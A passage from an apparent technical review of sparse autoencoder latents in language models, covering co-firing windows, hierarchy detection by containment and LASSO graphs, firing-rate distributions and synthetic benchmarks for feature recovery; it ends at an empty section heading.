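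The same study enlarges the window while keeping the latents fixed. It builds graphs for a biology textbook from Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, after discarding latents unrelated to biology. A latent is present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passes the latent's own threshold, and in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in at least one sentence there. Edge weights are Jaccard similarities. In the table, the middle column gives the share of edge weight that joins latents with the same main chapter. The last column gives the average distance between same-chapter latents divided by the average between latents from different chapters, so lower values mean that latents from the same chapter cluster more tightly.

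| Window | Edge weight within chapters | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87.0% | 0.83 |
| Paragraph | 81.1% | 0.78 |
| Subchapter | 57.5% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 23.0% | 0.98 |

Surprisingly, chapter-sized windows recover the chapters worst. The rule that a latent counts as present in a window if it appears in just one sentence probably explains much of this. If a latent appeared in 1% of sentences, spread evenly, it would be present in 95% of 300-sentence chapters and so would co-occur with nearly everything. A textbook also has a few dozen chapters at most, which leaves very few windows to count.

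The 87% is partly a result of how the latents were selected, which favoured those concentrated in particular parts of the book. The decline is more trustworthy, because the selection was the same at every level. Blocks of 256 tokens, roughly a paragraph or two of prose, are close to the window sizes that did best here.

Using blocks instead of tokens also makes rare pairs countable. With 200,000 blocks, two unrelated latents that each appear in 1% of them should co-occur about 20 times by chance, so zero co-occurrences would be evidence that the pair co-occurs less often than chance. Blocks from the same document aren't independent, however, so the evidence is weaker than 200,000 independent samples would provide.

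### Silencing and amplifying groups

Latents can fire together without their grouping affecting the model's output. Deng and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) tested whether grouping matters by intervening on groups of latents in Gemma-2-2b. They swapped one country for another, swapped the relation so that a question about a country's capital drew an answer about its language, and swapped both at once. As a baseline, they repeated the country experiments with only the most influential latent for each concept or relation.

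| What changes | Whole groups | Single latents |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

The groups therefore add something to their strongest members, though a single latent already achieves most of the effect.

Some groups are also quite specific. Silencing the groups for particular countries and facts left accuracy at 100% on questions about other countries and facts, and at 93% on word translation. The verb groups were much less specific. Silencing them reduced accuracy to 73% on countries, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions.

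Each prompt produced several groups, but usually only two or three had a marked effect when silenced, so co-activation alone does not guarantee influence. Deng and colleagues chose which groups to manipulate by hand, partly based on these effects, and merged several groups into one for translation and for verbs.

The result also does not extend to clusters based on shared documents. Deng and colleagues measured correlation across the tokens of one short prompt. If two latents are active only on the same single token, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each fires. A group for China can therefore include any latent that fires only on the word "China". The groups also join latents in adjacent layers. Each layer adds to a vector and passes it on, so a group may be one concept followed through the network.

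Li and colleagues grouped thousands of latents within one layer but did not intervene on them. Silencing any half of a dictionary would damage the model, so a fair test would compare the effect of silencing the code-and-mathematics group with that of silencing random groups of the same size and firing rates. It would also check whether silencing the code-and-mathematics group harms performance on code far more than on English.

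### Topics and independent samples

A generator that draws every sample independently can produce any pattern of co-firing within a sample, but it can't make a topic last from one sample to the next. The statistics of single samples then fix the statistics of every longer window. If A and B fire with probabilities p and q, and together with probability r, the probability that both appear somewhere in n samples is

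1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p − q + r)ⁿ

This leaves the designer nothing to adjust. Suppose 10% of blocks are code. Within code, two latents fire independently of each other, each on 1% of tokens, and they never fire elsewhere. The table compares such text with the output of a generator that matches all of the text's token-level statistics but draws each sample independently.

| | Text with topics | Independent samples |
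|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which each latent fires | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Lift, same token | 10 | 10 |
| Phi, same token | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Blocks of 256 in which each latent fires | 9.2% | 22.6% |
| Lift, same block | 10 | 1.03 |
| Phi, same block | 0.92 | 0.008 |

The two columns agree on every token-level number, but the block-level phi is 0.92 in the text and almost zero in the independent samples. Each latent also fires in more than twice as many blocks in the independent samples. Spectral clustering on block counts would find the code group in the text but almost nothing in the synthetic data.

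Dependence between tokens is strong in real models. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) examined two language models on text from The Pile and found that the previous 500 activations can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Geometry alone explains part of this, since any 500 independent directions in a 2,000-dimensional space capture on average a quarter of a random vector's variance. The paper also found that activations occupy more dimensions later in a text, which suggests that the number of active features grows with position. A generator with the same expected L0 for every sample would miss this growth too.

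Independent samples may lose little when used to compare standard SAEs. A standard SAE encodes each activation separately, and its training loss is a sum over tokens, so the order of the samples doesn't affect the best solution. Lubana and colleagues describe this as a built-in assumption that latents are independent over time. Synthetic data for such an SAE only has to reproduce the topic's effect on single tokens, the lift of 10 in the example, and independent samples can do that.

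Independent samples can't test methods that use context. Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new, but in independent samples earlier tokens predict nothing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, because an SAE design that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Independent samples also satisfy the SAE's assumption of independence over time by construction, so success on them is weak evidence that a design can handle topics that persist.

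The simplest remedy is to draw a topic, keep it for a run of samples, and let each feature fire at its rate for that topic. The designer then has to set the share of each topic, the length of the runs and the firing rates within each topic, and can use block counts from real text to guide all three choices. Prieto and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each window as one sample, so that "December" and "Christmas" appear in the same vector. However, each sample then contains every common word from 20 lines or paragraphs, which makes it a poor model of the activation at a single token.

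## Telling hierarchy and direct dependence from shared context

Several arrangements could produce the worked table, in which latent A fires on 10,000 tokens, latent B on 2,000, and both on 1,500. B could be a special case of a general concept A, as it appeared earlier. But suppose a third latent C, for legal text, fires on 13,333 tokens. On those tokens A fires 75% of the time and B 15%, independently of each other, and neither fires anywhere else. This gives the same counts, and therefore the same lift, phi and both containments, although B is not a kind of A. A and B could also be near-duplicates, two latents for one concept, with B's threshold so high that it fires mainly on the strongest cases.

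A benchmark designer would want to model these cases differently. A child feature should fire only when its parent does, while a shared context should be modeled as a topic that raises the firing rates of both features. Near-duplicates should probably become a single feature.

Counting how often three latents fire together can separate some of the cases. A and B fire together on 1,500 of the 13,333 tokens where C fires, as expected if they were independent, so their lift within legal text is 1. If A and B were directly linked, it would still be above 1. But a dictionary of 131,000 latents has about 375 trillion triples, and it may not contain a latent for legal text.

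### Feature families

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for hierarchy using containment and firing rates. They trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings of the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. Each abstract has a single embedding vector, so two latents co-occur if both are active on the same abstract. A "feature family" is a general latent and the more specific latents that fire with it. One astrophysics family includes latents for machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, transformers, Gaussian processes and regression.

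The method starts with latents that have reliable labels. One language model labelled each latent and another used the label to predict which abstracts would activate it. O'Neill and colleagues kept latents whose predictions had an F1 score and a correlation with the real firings of at least 0.8. They counted the abstracts Cᵢⱼ on which latents i and j both fire and divided by i's own count fᵢ:

Cᵢⱼ(norm) = Cᵢⱼ / (fᵢ + ε)

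This is the containment of i's firings in j's, apart from ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They discarded values below 0.1 and treated the rest as links in a graph.

O'Neill and colleagues took a maximum spanning tree from this graph, which is the set of links with the largest total weight that connects the latents without forming a loop. Each link points from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less. A latent with no incoming link is a root, and its family is every latent that can be reached from it by following the links. They then removed the parents, built a new tree from the remaining latents, and repeated this for three rounds in all. They treated two families as duplicates if their Jaccard overlap was above 0.6.

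The repeated rounds are necessary because a spanning tree built on containment tends to flatten a hierarchy. Suppose a "neural networks" latent fires on every abstract where a "transformers" latent does. A third latent, "vision transformers", fires on 100 abstracts and shares 90 of them with "transformers". It must share at least those 90 with "neural networks" too, and might share 95. If each link's weight is the fraction of the rarer latent's firings that the two latents share, the three weights are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. A tree can't contain a loop, so it drops the weakest link, the one between "transformers" and "vision transformers". "Vision transformers" then becomes a direct child of "neural networks", and the lost link returns only after "neural networks" is removed. O'Neill and colleagues found that the first two or three rounds produced additional, smaller families and later rounds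 produced few new ones.

The threshold of 0.1 is also lenient. A latent can count as a child even if the parent is active for only a tenth of the child's firings, and a parent active on more than 10% of abstracts would usually meet the threshold with unrelated latents. The arrows add no check, because their direction depends only on which latent fires more often.

O'Neill and colleagues expected children to fire with their parent but rarely with each other. This makes sense for topics because a paper on neural networks usually concerns one or two kinds of network. The tree also favours such families, since it links two latents directly instead if they co-fire more with each other than with their common parent.

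Two ratios measure the pattern. The parent-child ratio divides the average co-occurrence between a parent and its children by the average between two children. The block ratio divides the average co-occurrence inside families by the average outside them. A second version of the block ratio weights each co-occurrence by activation strength. The table gives medians, and its last column gives the share of latents in a family with a reliable label.

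| Abstracts | Active latents / width | Family size | Parent-child ratio | Block ratio | Block ratio, weighted | In a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 16 / 3,072 | 6 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 32 / 6,144 | 6 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 64 / 9,216 | 7 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 16 / 3,072 | 5 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.89 | 23% |
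| Machine learning | 32 / 6,144 | 5 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 64 / 9,216 | 7 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 41% |

The parent-child ratio doesn't correct for firing rates, so a value of 11 isn't strong evidence that siblings avoid each other. *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses a toy hierarchy whose parent fires on 25% of samples. Each of three children fires with probability 0.15 when the parent is active and never otherwise. If the children are independent of each other given the parent, a parent and child co-fire on 3.75% of samples and two children on 0.56%, a ratio of 6.7. That is close to the 6.87 of the largest astrophysics SAE, even though the toy siblings don't avoid each other. When siblings are independent given the parent, the ratio equals the parent's firing rate divided by a child's, so a value of 11 may mean only that parents fire eleven times as often as their children.

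The machine-learning results are weaker still. At 1.22, siblings in the largest SAE fire together nearly as often as they fire with their parent.

The block ratios have a different problem because O'Neill and colleagues formed the families from the same co-occurrences that the ratios measure. Even noise would therefore tend to give a ratio above 1, and a comparison with shuffled data would show how far above. In the smaller machine-learning SAEs, the blocks also disappear when activation strength is taken into account. O'Neill and colleagues describe their low-quality families as mostly spurious. Families with a higher parent-child ratio were somewhat easier to interpret, but the rank correlation was only 0.22.

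### One-sided co-firing in language models

Later studies tested the same idea on language models and found that containment often identifies the wrong parents. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from GPT-2 Small. One latent has no clear meaning but fires on 20% of tokens, including nearly all the tokens where many specific latents fire, so it counts as the parent of all of them. Another latent fires on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children include a latent for political words such as "Republican", because the time latent is also weakly active on those words. An activation threshold like the 1.5 that Clarke and colleagues used might remove the second error but not the first.

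Cao and colleagues add a requirement about directions. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to detect when the child fires, and take the probe's weights d* as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is the smaller of two similarities:

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where the other two vectors are decoder directions. The political latent fails because the time latent's direction has little to do with politics. Direction is not enough by itself, though. For the probe trained on a "Monday" latent, a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" scored higher than the time latent, although it is no parent of "Monday".

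Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured how often containment corresponds to a real "kind of" relation. They used 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and about 169,000 words and word pieces from its vocabulary, each placed after the same kind of short prompt. They counted one latent as below another if at least 70% of the tokens that activate the first also activate the second. They then paired each lower latent with the smallest latent above it, its "upper" latent. A language model wrote a rule for each latent from examples. A pair passed if the lower latent's tokens fit the upper latent's rule and the upper latent's remaining tokens did not fit the lower latent's rule.

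The result depended almost entirely on how often the parent latent fired. When the parent fired on fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% of 40 pairs passed, including latents for Reuters and CNN under one for news media. Between 1% and 10%, 32% of 37 pairs passed, and above 10%, only one of 37 did. Controls with a random parent of the same size never passed. However, 87% of children had a parent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Zhang and colleagues pooled nearly 270,000 latents from all 36 SAEs, so parent and child may come from different dictionaries, and the 87% might not hold within one SAE. Capping the parent's firing rate looks like the easiest way to improve any search based on containment.

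The measured amount of hierarchy also varies with L0. Zhang and colleagues compared latents for a first letter with latents for narrower groups of words starting with that letter. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the letter latent fired on 41% of the narrower latent's tokens at an L0 of 40, 91% at 160 and 99% at 640. The 41% figure largely reflects absorption. The 99% figure is also weak evidence of hierarchy, because at an L0 of 640 the "letter" latent fires on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters. A designer who set a containment threshold of 0.9 would miss this hierarchy at an L0 of 40 and find it at 160 and 640, even though the language model is the same.

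A child can also have more than one parent. The latent for a letter tends to fire when the letter is near the start of a word, so words beginning with "tw" can belong under both "t" and "w". Across the SAEs, 96% of two-letter prefixes lay within the latent for their first letter and 44% within the latent for their second. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) also objects that single-parent trees leave out such cases, and lists redundancy and indirect ancestry among the causes of false parent-child links. Its method tests a child's full set of parents against no parents, a smaller set, or different parents.

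*HiPACE* (2026) includes the kind of control that the feature families lack. It tests for parent-child structure in the decoder directions of Pythia-160m SAEs by comparing word groups from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, with randomly assembled groups of siblings. The WordNet groups followed the predicted pattern. But moving activations along parent and child directions had similar effects on the model's output for the parent category, so intervening on one latent may not show which of two related latents is the parent.

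Some SAE designs build in a hierarchy instead of detecting one afterward. *TaxoSAE* (2026) trains one SAE for each level of a taxonomy chosen in advance, and *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives each general latent a small subspace of children. Tree SAE prevents a child from firing when its parent is inactive, and moves inactive children to parents with a large training loss. This reallocation partly determines how many children each parent has, so that number would be a poor estimate of branching in the language model.

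### Controlling for the other latents

A regression that predicts each latent from many others at once can remove links that come from shared context. In the legal-text example, an ordinary regression of A on B alone gives a coefficient of 0.74. When C is added, its coefficient is 0.75 and B's falls to zero, because B's firing adds no information about A once C is known.

The same logic corrects the spanning tree's error. Suppose "vision transformers" fires only when "transformers" does, and "transformers" fires only when "neural networks" does. Once the regression includes "transformers", the other two latents no longer help predict each other, so the direct link between them disappears.

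*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) turned this into a method for large numbers of variables. For each variable zᵢ, it chooses coefficients βᵢⱼ that minimise

Σₜ (zᵢ(t) − Σⱼ βᵢⱼ zⱼ(t))² + λ Σⱼ |βᵢⱼ|

where t runs over samples and j over all the other variables. The LASSO penalty, the term with λ, pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. Variables with nonzero coefficients are zᵢ's neighbours in the graph. For sparse graphs and Gaussian data, the estimated graph approaches the true one as the sample grows.

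*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 workshop paper, fits one LASSO regression per SAE latent. Its detailed counts come from a preliminary run on Gemma-2-27b, which used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 131,000 latents at layer 10 and random sequences from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. On average, 133.7 latents were active per token.

Regressing every latent on 131,000 others would be slow and unreliable, so the procedure first computes correlations between pairs, corrects for the huge number of tests, and keeps the strongest candidates for each latent. It then searches for a suitable λ and uses a LASSO regression to select among these candidates. It keeps a link only if each latent selects the other. The procedure repeats these steps on 30 random samples, and for each sample it runs a control in which it shuffles every latent's activations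 separately. The cluster counts of Clarke and colleagues lacked such a control.

| Samples in which a link appears | Links in real data | Links expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

If a link is counted after appearing only once, almost all the links are noise. Requiring it to appear at least twice reduces the estimated share of false links to 3.5%. The remaining graph joins only about one in 150,000 pairs of latents, while a single token with 134 active latents has about 8,900 co-firing pairs.

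The number of links depends heavily on how many of the 30 runs a link must appear in. If the samples are independent, a link that the regressions detect 10% of the time has an 82% chance of appearing at least twice, so the 57,047 links include many weak ones. A link that they detect 90% of the time has only a 4% chance of appearing in all 30 runs, so the 302 links leave out many that are quite reliable. With only 200 activation samples per latent, the regressions probably also missed real links.

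The 302 links connected 227 latents, 98 of them in one large component. Many of the smallest components consisted of near-duplicate latents with similar decoder directions. Several medium-sized components were grammatical, such as nine latents for possessive pronouns, nine for forms of "to be", and seven for "which", "who" or "that" before a verb. Groups within the large component were less coherent. The strictest cut-off thus seems to favour common grammatical patterns, and a generator based on it alone would have little topic structure.

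The workshop paper built graphs from Gemma Scope SAEs on FineWeb and on WMDP-bio, a biology dataset for research on hazardous knowledge. It screened candidates by the tokens on which latents are active instead of by correlation. The graphs were again sparse and stable under resampling, with many neighbourhoods of related latents. Some of their organisation appeared in both datasets and some in only one. Neither decoder similarity nor raw correlation explained the graphs well, so the regressions do more than reproduce a ranking of pairs by correlation.

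The shuffled controls show that linked latents depend on each other, but not that the dependence is direct, because shuffling also destroys shared context. If the legal-text latent failed the screening, or the dictionary never had one, A and B would stay linked and still score well above the control. A stricter control would shuffle each latent's activations only among tokens from the same topic or document, which would preserve the context and break any closer relation.

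The method's developer also warns that the result refines the correlation structure and can't recover a relation that the initial screening discarded. A link that recurs in repeated samples of one dataset is a reliable property of the latents in that dataset, but the latents may still misrepresent the model's features.

The developer also notes that SAE activations are not Gaussian, so the graph is only an approximation to true conditional dependence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that Gaussian methods give inconsistent estimates on such data. It proposes an Ising model, which describes only whether each latent fires. With sₐ as +1 for an active latent and −1 for a silent one, the probability of a firing pattern is proportional to

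exp(Σₐ hₐsₐ + Σₐ﹤ᵦ Jₐᵦsₐsᵦ)

The hₐ terms control individual firing rates. If a coupling Jₐᵦ is zero, the two latents are independent given all the others. Strict hierarchy is also hard for this model to represent, because it requires infinitely large parameters to ensure that a child never fires without its parent.

### Settings for a generator

A conditional graph removes many of the indirect links that containment can't, but it is undirected, so containment is still needed to give the direction. Using both on the same dictionary would distinguish hierarchy and direct dependence from shared context in most cases, though absorption would still cause some errors.

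| Relation | Share of B's firings with A | Share of A's firings with B | Link after controlling for other latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is a kind of A | High | Low | Yes |
| A is B's grandparent | High | Low | No, if the parent has a latent |
| Near-duplicates | High | Usually high | Yes, with similar directions |
| Shared context only | Varies | Varies | No, if the context has a latent |

The feature families are only a loose guide to tree depth. Few new families appeared after three rounds, but O'Neill and colleagues attribute this partly to the sparsity of their thresholded graph. One could get a better estimate by taking the links that remain after the regressions, pointing each from the broader latent to the narrower one, and counting the steps in the longest chains.

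The evidence for branching is firmer. The median family has five to seven members including the parent, so a parent has at most four to six children, and fewer if some members are grandchildren. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a clean family, so a generator might leave most features outside any tree. These figures come from abstracts in two scientific fields, and token-level values could be quite different. A designer should also allow some features to have two parents.

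To set exclusivity among siblings, a designer can count firings within the parent's tokens. If the parent fires on P tokens, two children fire on c₁ and c₂ of those, and both children fire on c₁₂, their lift within the parent is

c₁₂P / (c₁c₂)

A value of 1 means the siblings are independent given the parent, as in the toy hierarchy, and 0 means they never fire together. The measure corrects for firing rates, which make the parent-child ratio hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues report that siblings in Tree SAE co-fire less than 3% of the time, but that can't show exclusivity without the rate at which each child fires. In a TopK SAE, the limit on active latents will also reduce co-firing to some extent.

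The generator should match the number of direct links per latent, because the share of pairs that are linked depends on the number of latents. The 57,047 links in Gemma-2-27b amount to 0.44 per latent, or about 7,100 in a generator with 16,384 features. Matching the share of linked pairs instead would give only about 890. Pairs with high lift but no direct link are better candidates for a shared topic. With a shared topic, the generator can make legal terms fire together, for example, without treating them as parents and children of one another.

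## How often latents fire, and synthetic data that copies the long tail

A generator needs a firing rate for every feature before it can link any two of them. The average rate is L0 divided by the number of features, but the rates of real latents differ by a factor of several million.

### From dense latents to dead ones

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report firing rates in *Position* for a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on 500 million tokens from layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They also trained the SAE again from a different random start, paired the latents across the two runs, and measured the cosine similarity between the directions in each pair.

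| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Each band spans a factor of about 22 in firing rate. About 62% of the latents are in the middle band, firing between once in 18,500 tokens and once in 830. At least one of the 33 latents in the top band fires on more than half of all tokens. The bands add up to 16,263 latents, and the missing 121 probably never fired. The rarest latents are also the least reproducible (last column), so a count for one of them depends partly on the random start.

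The share of dead latents varies far more between dictionaries. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, cites a dictionary of 34 million latents in which 64.7% were dead. In the SAEs that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2b for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, only 0.1% fired less than once per million tokens. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to text embeddings, reports dead shares from about 1% to 29%. In the worst case, 2,713 of 9,216 latents were dead. Adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error cut that to 38. The embeddings were the same both times, so the dead share reflects how the SAE was trained, and a generator doesn't need to copy it.

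### What the dense latents do

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are also training failures. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2b, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before, so something in the activations must produce them.

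They then examined what dense latents do in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is information a model always needs. Others respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as a group. In layer 25, 21 dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. The latent for R fires on 16% of tokens, whereas a narrower one for "br" fires on 0.6%. Another group affects how spread out the model's next-token predictions are.

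The middle layers contain a stranger kind of latent, whose activation may track one topic in one text and a different topic in the next. Steering the model along such a latent's direction often moved its output towards the topic the latent had tracked in that text. A language model that compared the output with examples from other texts usually couldn't identify which way the output had been steered.

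Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Still, a generator without any dense features would probably be wrong. The choice of dictionary to measure matters here because the newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs were trained with a penalty on frequent firing that stopped dense latents from forming. Anyone going by their firing rates would conclude that the model has no dense features.

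Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens are paired with another latent that points in nearly the opposite direction. Latent activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative, such as being early or late in a sentence. Copying the counts into synthetic data would create two common features that rarely fire together, whereas a single feature with a signed value would be closer to what the model seems to do.

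### Fitting a Zipf law

Word frequencies are a familiar example of a long-tailed distribution. Under Zipf's law, the r-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/rˢ, with s close to 1, so the hundredth most common word is about a tenth as common as the tenth. Some papers instead report the exponent of the distribution of frequencies, which is 1 + 1/s, as *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) explains. An exponent of 2 in one paper can therefore mean the same as an exponent of 1 in another.

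To fit the law to a dictionary, researchers count each latent's firings, rank the latents from most to least frequent, and take logarithms of rank and rate. The law then becomes a straight line,

log f(r) = log C − s log r

and least-squares regression gives the slope, −s. R² is the share of the variation in log f that the line accounts for.

The plain law breaks down at the top of an SAE's ranking. Take a dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 32. If s is 1 and the rates add up to 32, the most frequent latent would have to fire 2.9 times per token, which is impossible. A version due to Mandelbrot, which *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) applies to language-model text, adds an offset q:

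f(r) = C / (r + q)ˢ

The offset flattens the top of the curve and hardly affects the rest. With q at 6.8, the most frequent latent in the example fires on 49% of tokens.

That offset comes from Ayonrinde, who in 2024 fitted this curve to public SAEs for GPT-2 and found an exponent of about 1.0 and an R² of 0.982. For ranks 100 to 20,000, R² was 0.996. Past rank 20,000, latents fired less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde called the worst of these latents "dying" and suggested that latents that seldom fire receive few training updates, become less useful and then fire even less. The remedy was an SAE that assigns each latent a quota of tokens according to the fitted law. Firing rates measured on such an SAE would only reproduce the law used to set the quotas.

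Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the line without an offset to three TopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. The exponents ranged from 1.00 to 1.20, and R² from 0.868 to 0.887. They also found that the rarest latents fire less often than a power law predicts. Their sample of 100,000 tokens is too small to measure these latents well, since a latent that fires fewer than ten times per million tokens would be expected to fire less than once in the sample.

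An R² of 0.88 is also weaker evidence of a power law than it looks. Ranked data always slope downwards, so a straight line fits almost any ranking fairly well. If the logarithms of the rates were spread evenly over a range, the rates would not follow a power law, but the regression would still give an R² of 0.75. If the logarithms followed a bell curve, the R² would be about 0.82. The regression also depends mostly on rare latents, because half of the latents in any dictionary fall within the last factor of two in rank.

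The Pythia dictionary looks more like the bell curve. The first band in the table holds 33 latents and the second holds 3,548. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, each band would hold about 22 times as many latents as the band above it, so the second would hold about 730 and the third would hold the rest of the dictionary. In addition, 2,669 latents fire too rarely to fit the law.

The exponent also depends on what is counted. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) counts the images in which each latent of an image SAE fires, and finds exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 across seven datasets. A designer who wants token-level rates shouldn't use an exponent from counts over whole images or documents.

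### Three synthetic tails

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) varies the steepness of the long tail, while the other two designs in the table use a fixed shape.

| | Song and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 400,000, in 50,000 clusters | 3,200 | 3,072 to 12,288 |
| Dimensions | 20 | 100 | 768 |
| Active features per sample | 8 | 20 on average | 60 on average |
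| Frequencies | Two-phase Zipf law for clusters | Log-uniform, 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·² | Zipf law, exponent 0 to 1 |
| Which features fire together | Features from one cluster | Independent | Independent |

Song and colleagues assign the frequencies to clusters, which act like topics. Each sample draws one cluster and then eight features from it. The first 40,000 clusters follow the Mandelbrot curve with an exponent of 1.05 and an offset of 5. After that the exponent jumps to 30, which reduces the frequency about 800-fold by the last cluster. They chose this shape because the tail of word frequencies in The Pile also steepens.

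Most of that tail never reaches the SAE. By the formula, each cluster beyond about rank 9,600 would be expected to appear less than once in the 100,000 training samples, and four fifths of the clusters are beyond that rank. Each cluster also contains only about eight features, so drawing one activates nearly all of its features together. If all eight fire with independent Gaussian strengths, as in the simpler version of this generator, many other sets of eight directions would produce the same data, and no method could identify the true ones. The experiment measures stability, though, and is still informative about that. With at least 1,000 latents, frequent latents had clearly more similar directions across training runs than rare ones, as in Pythia.

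In a smaller experiment, an SAE had only 80 latents to represent 800 features, which were divided into ten equal clusters. When cluster frequencies followed a Zipf law with an exponent of 1, the number of latents matched to a cluster grew roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.34. By that formula, the most common cluster gets about 36 of the 80 latents and the rarest gets one or two, although both contain 80 features. Counting latents would therefore greatly overstate the share of the model's features that belong to common topics.

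### Good reconstruction, poor recovery

Korznikov and colleagues test directly whether SAEs recover the true features in synthetic data. The data has 3,200 features with random directions, 32 times as many as it has dimensions. Each feature fires with its own probability, and its strength comes from a log-normal distribution centred near 1. They train BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs with the correct width and L0, and score each SAE by comparing every true feature with the most similar latent direction.

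In one setting, every feature fires on 0.625% of samples. In the other, each feature's firing rate is drawn log-uniformly between 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻¹·², or about 3 to 63,000 firings per million samples. The Gemma Scope report by Lieberum and colleagues is cited as evidence that real activations have such a long tail. The log-uniform distribution is wider and flatter than the Pythia counts, and it isn't a Zipf law. A band as wide as those in the Pythia table would hold 31% of the features, while Pythia's fullest band holds 62% of the latents.

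| | Constant rate | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | about 67% | 71% |
| Features they recovered | almost none | 7–9% |
| Features TopK recovered | 99.9% | 43% |

With the long tail, TopK also explained 71% of the variance. It recovered about five times as many features as the other designs, but the reconstruction score didn't reflect this difference.

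The recovered features were almost all frequent ones. A simple explanation is that missing a feature increases the training loss roughly in proportion to how often the feature fires, so the most common feature matters about 20,000 times as much as the rarest. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent, the top 7% to 9% would account for 50% to 59% of all firings, and the 43% that TopK recovered would account for almost 99%. Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more features of medium frequency, but missed some of the most common.

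Frequency can't explain the constant-rate result, because every feature matters equally there. Counting a feature as recovered when its cosine similarity is above 0.8, BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered nearly all of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of active latents leaves training less room to find other solutions. The size of the gap is still surprising, because the true number of active features varies between samples, which should suit BatchTopK better.

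They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where firing rates fall from 0.4 to 0.0005 following a Zipf law with an exponent of 0.5. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their best-matching latents was 0.83 for TopK, about 0.5 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs generally the best on the same benchmark. Training details must therefore matter a great deal, and the 7% to 9% shouldn't be read as a fixed property of those three architectures.

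TopK's success may not carry over to language models. On Gemma-2-2b, TopK SAEs with parts frozen at random values were competitive with fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data.

The low dimension also makes their test hard, because random directions in 100 dimensions overlap quite a lot. When 20 features of strength 1 are active, the other 19 typically add noise of about 0.44 along any one feature's direction. In the design of Choi and colleagues, with 60 active features in 768 dimensions, the noise is about 0.28. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlated features would only make recovery harder. That seems likely, but a higher dimension could make recovery easier.

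### Changing the exponent

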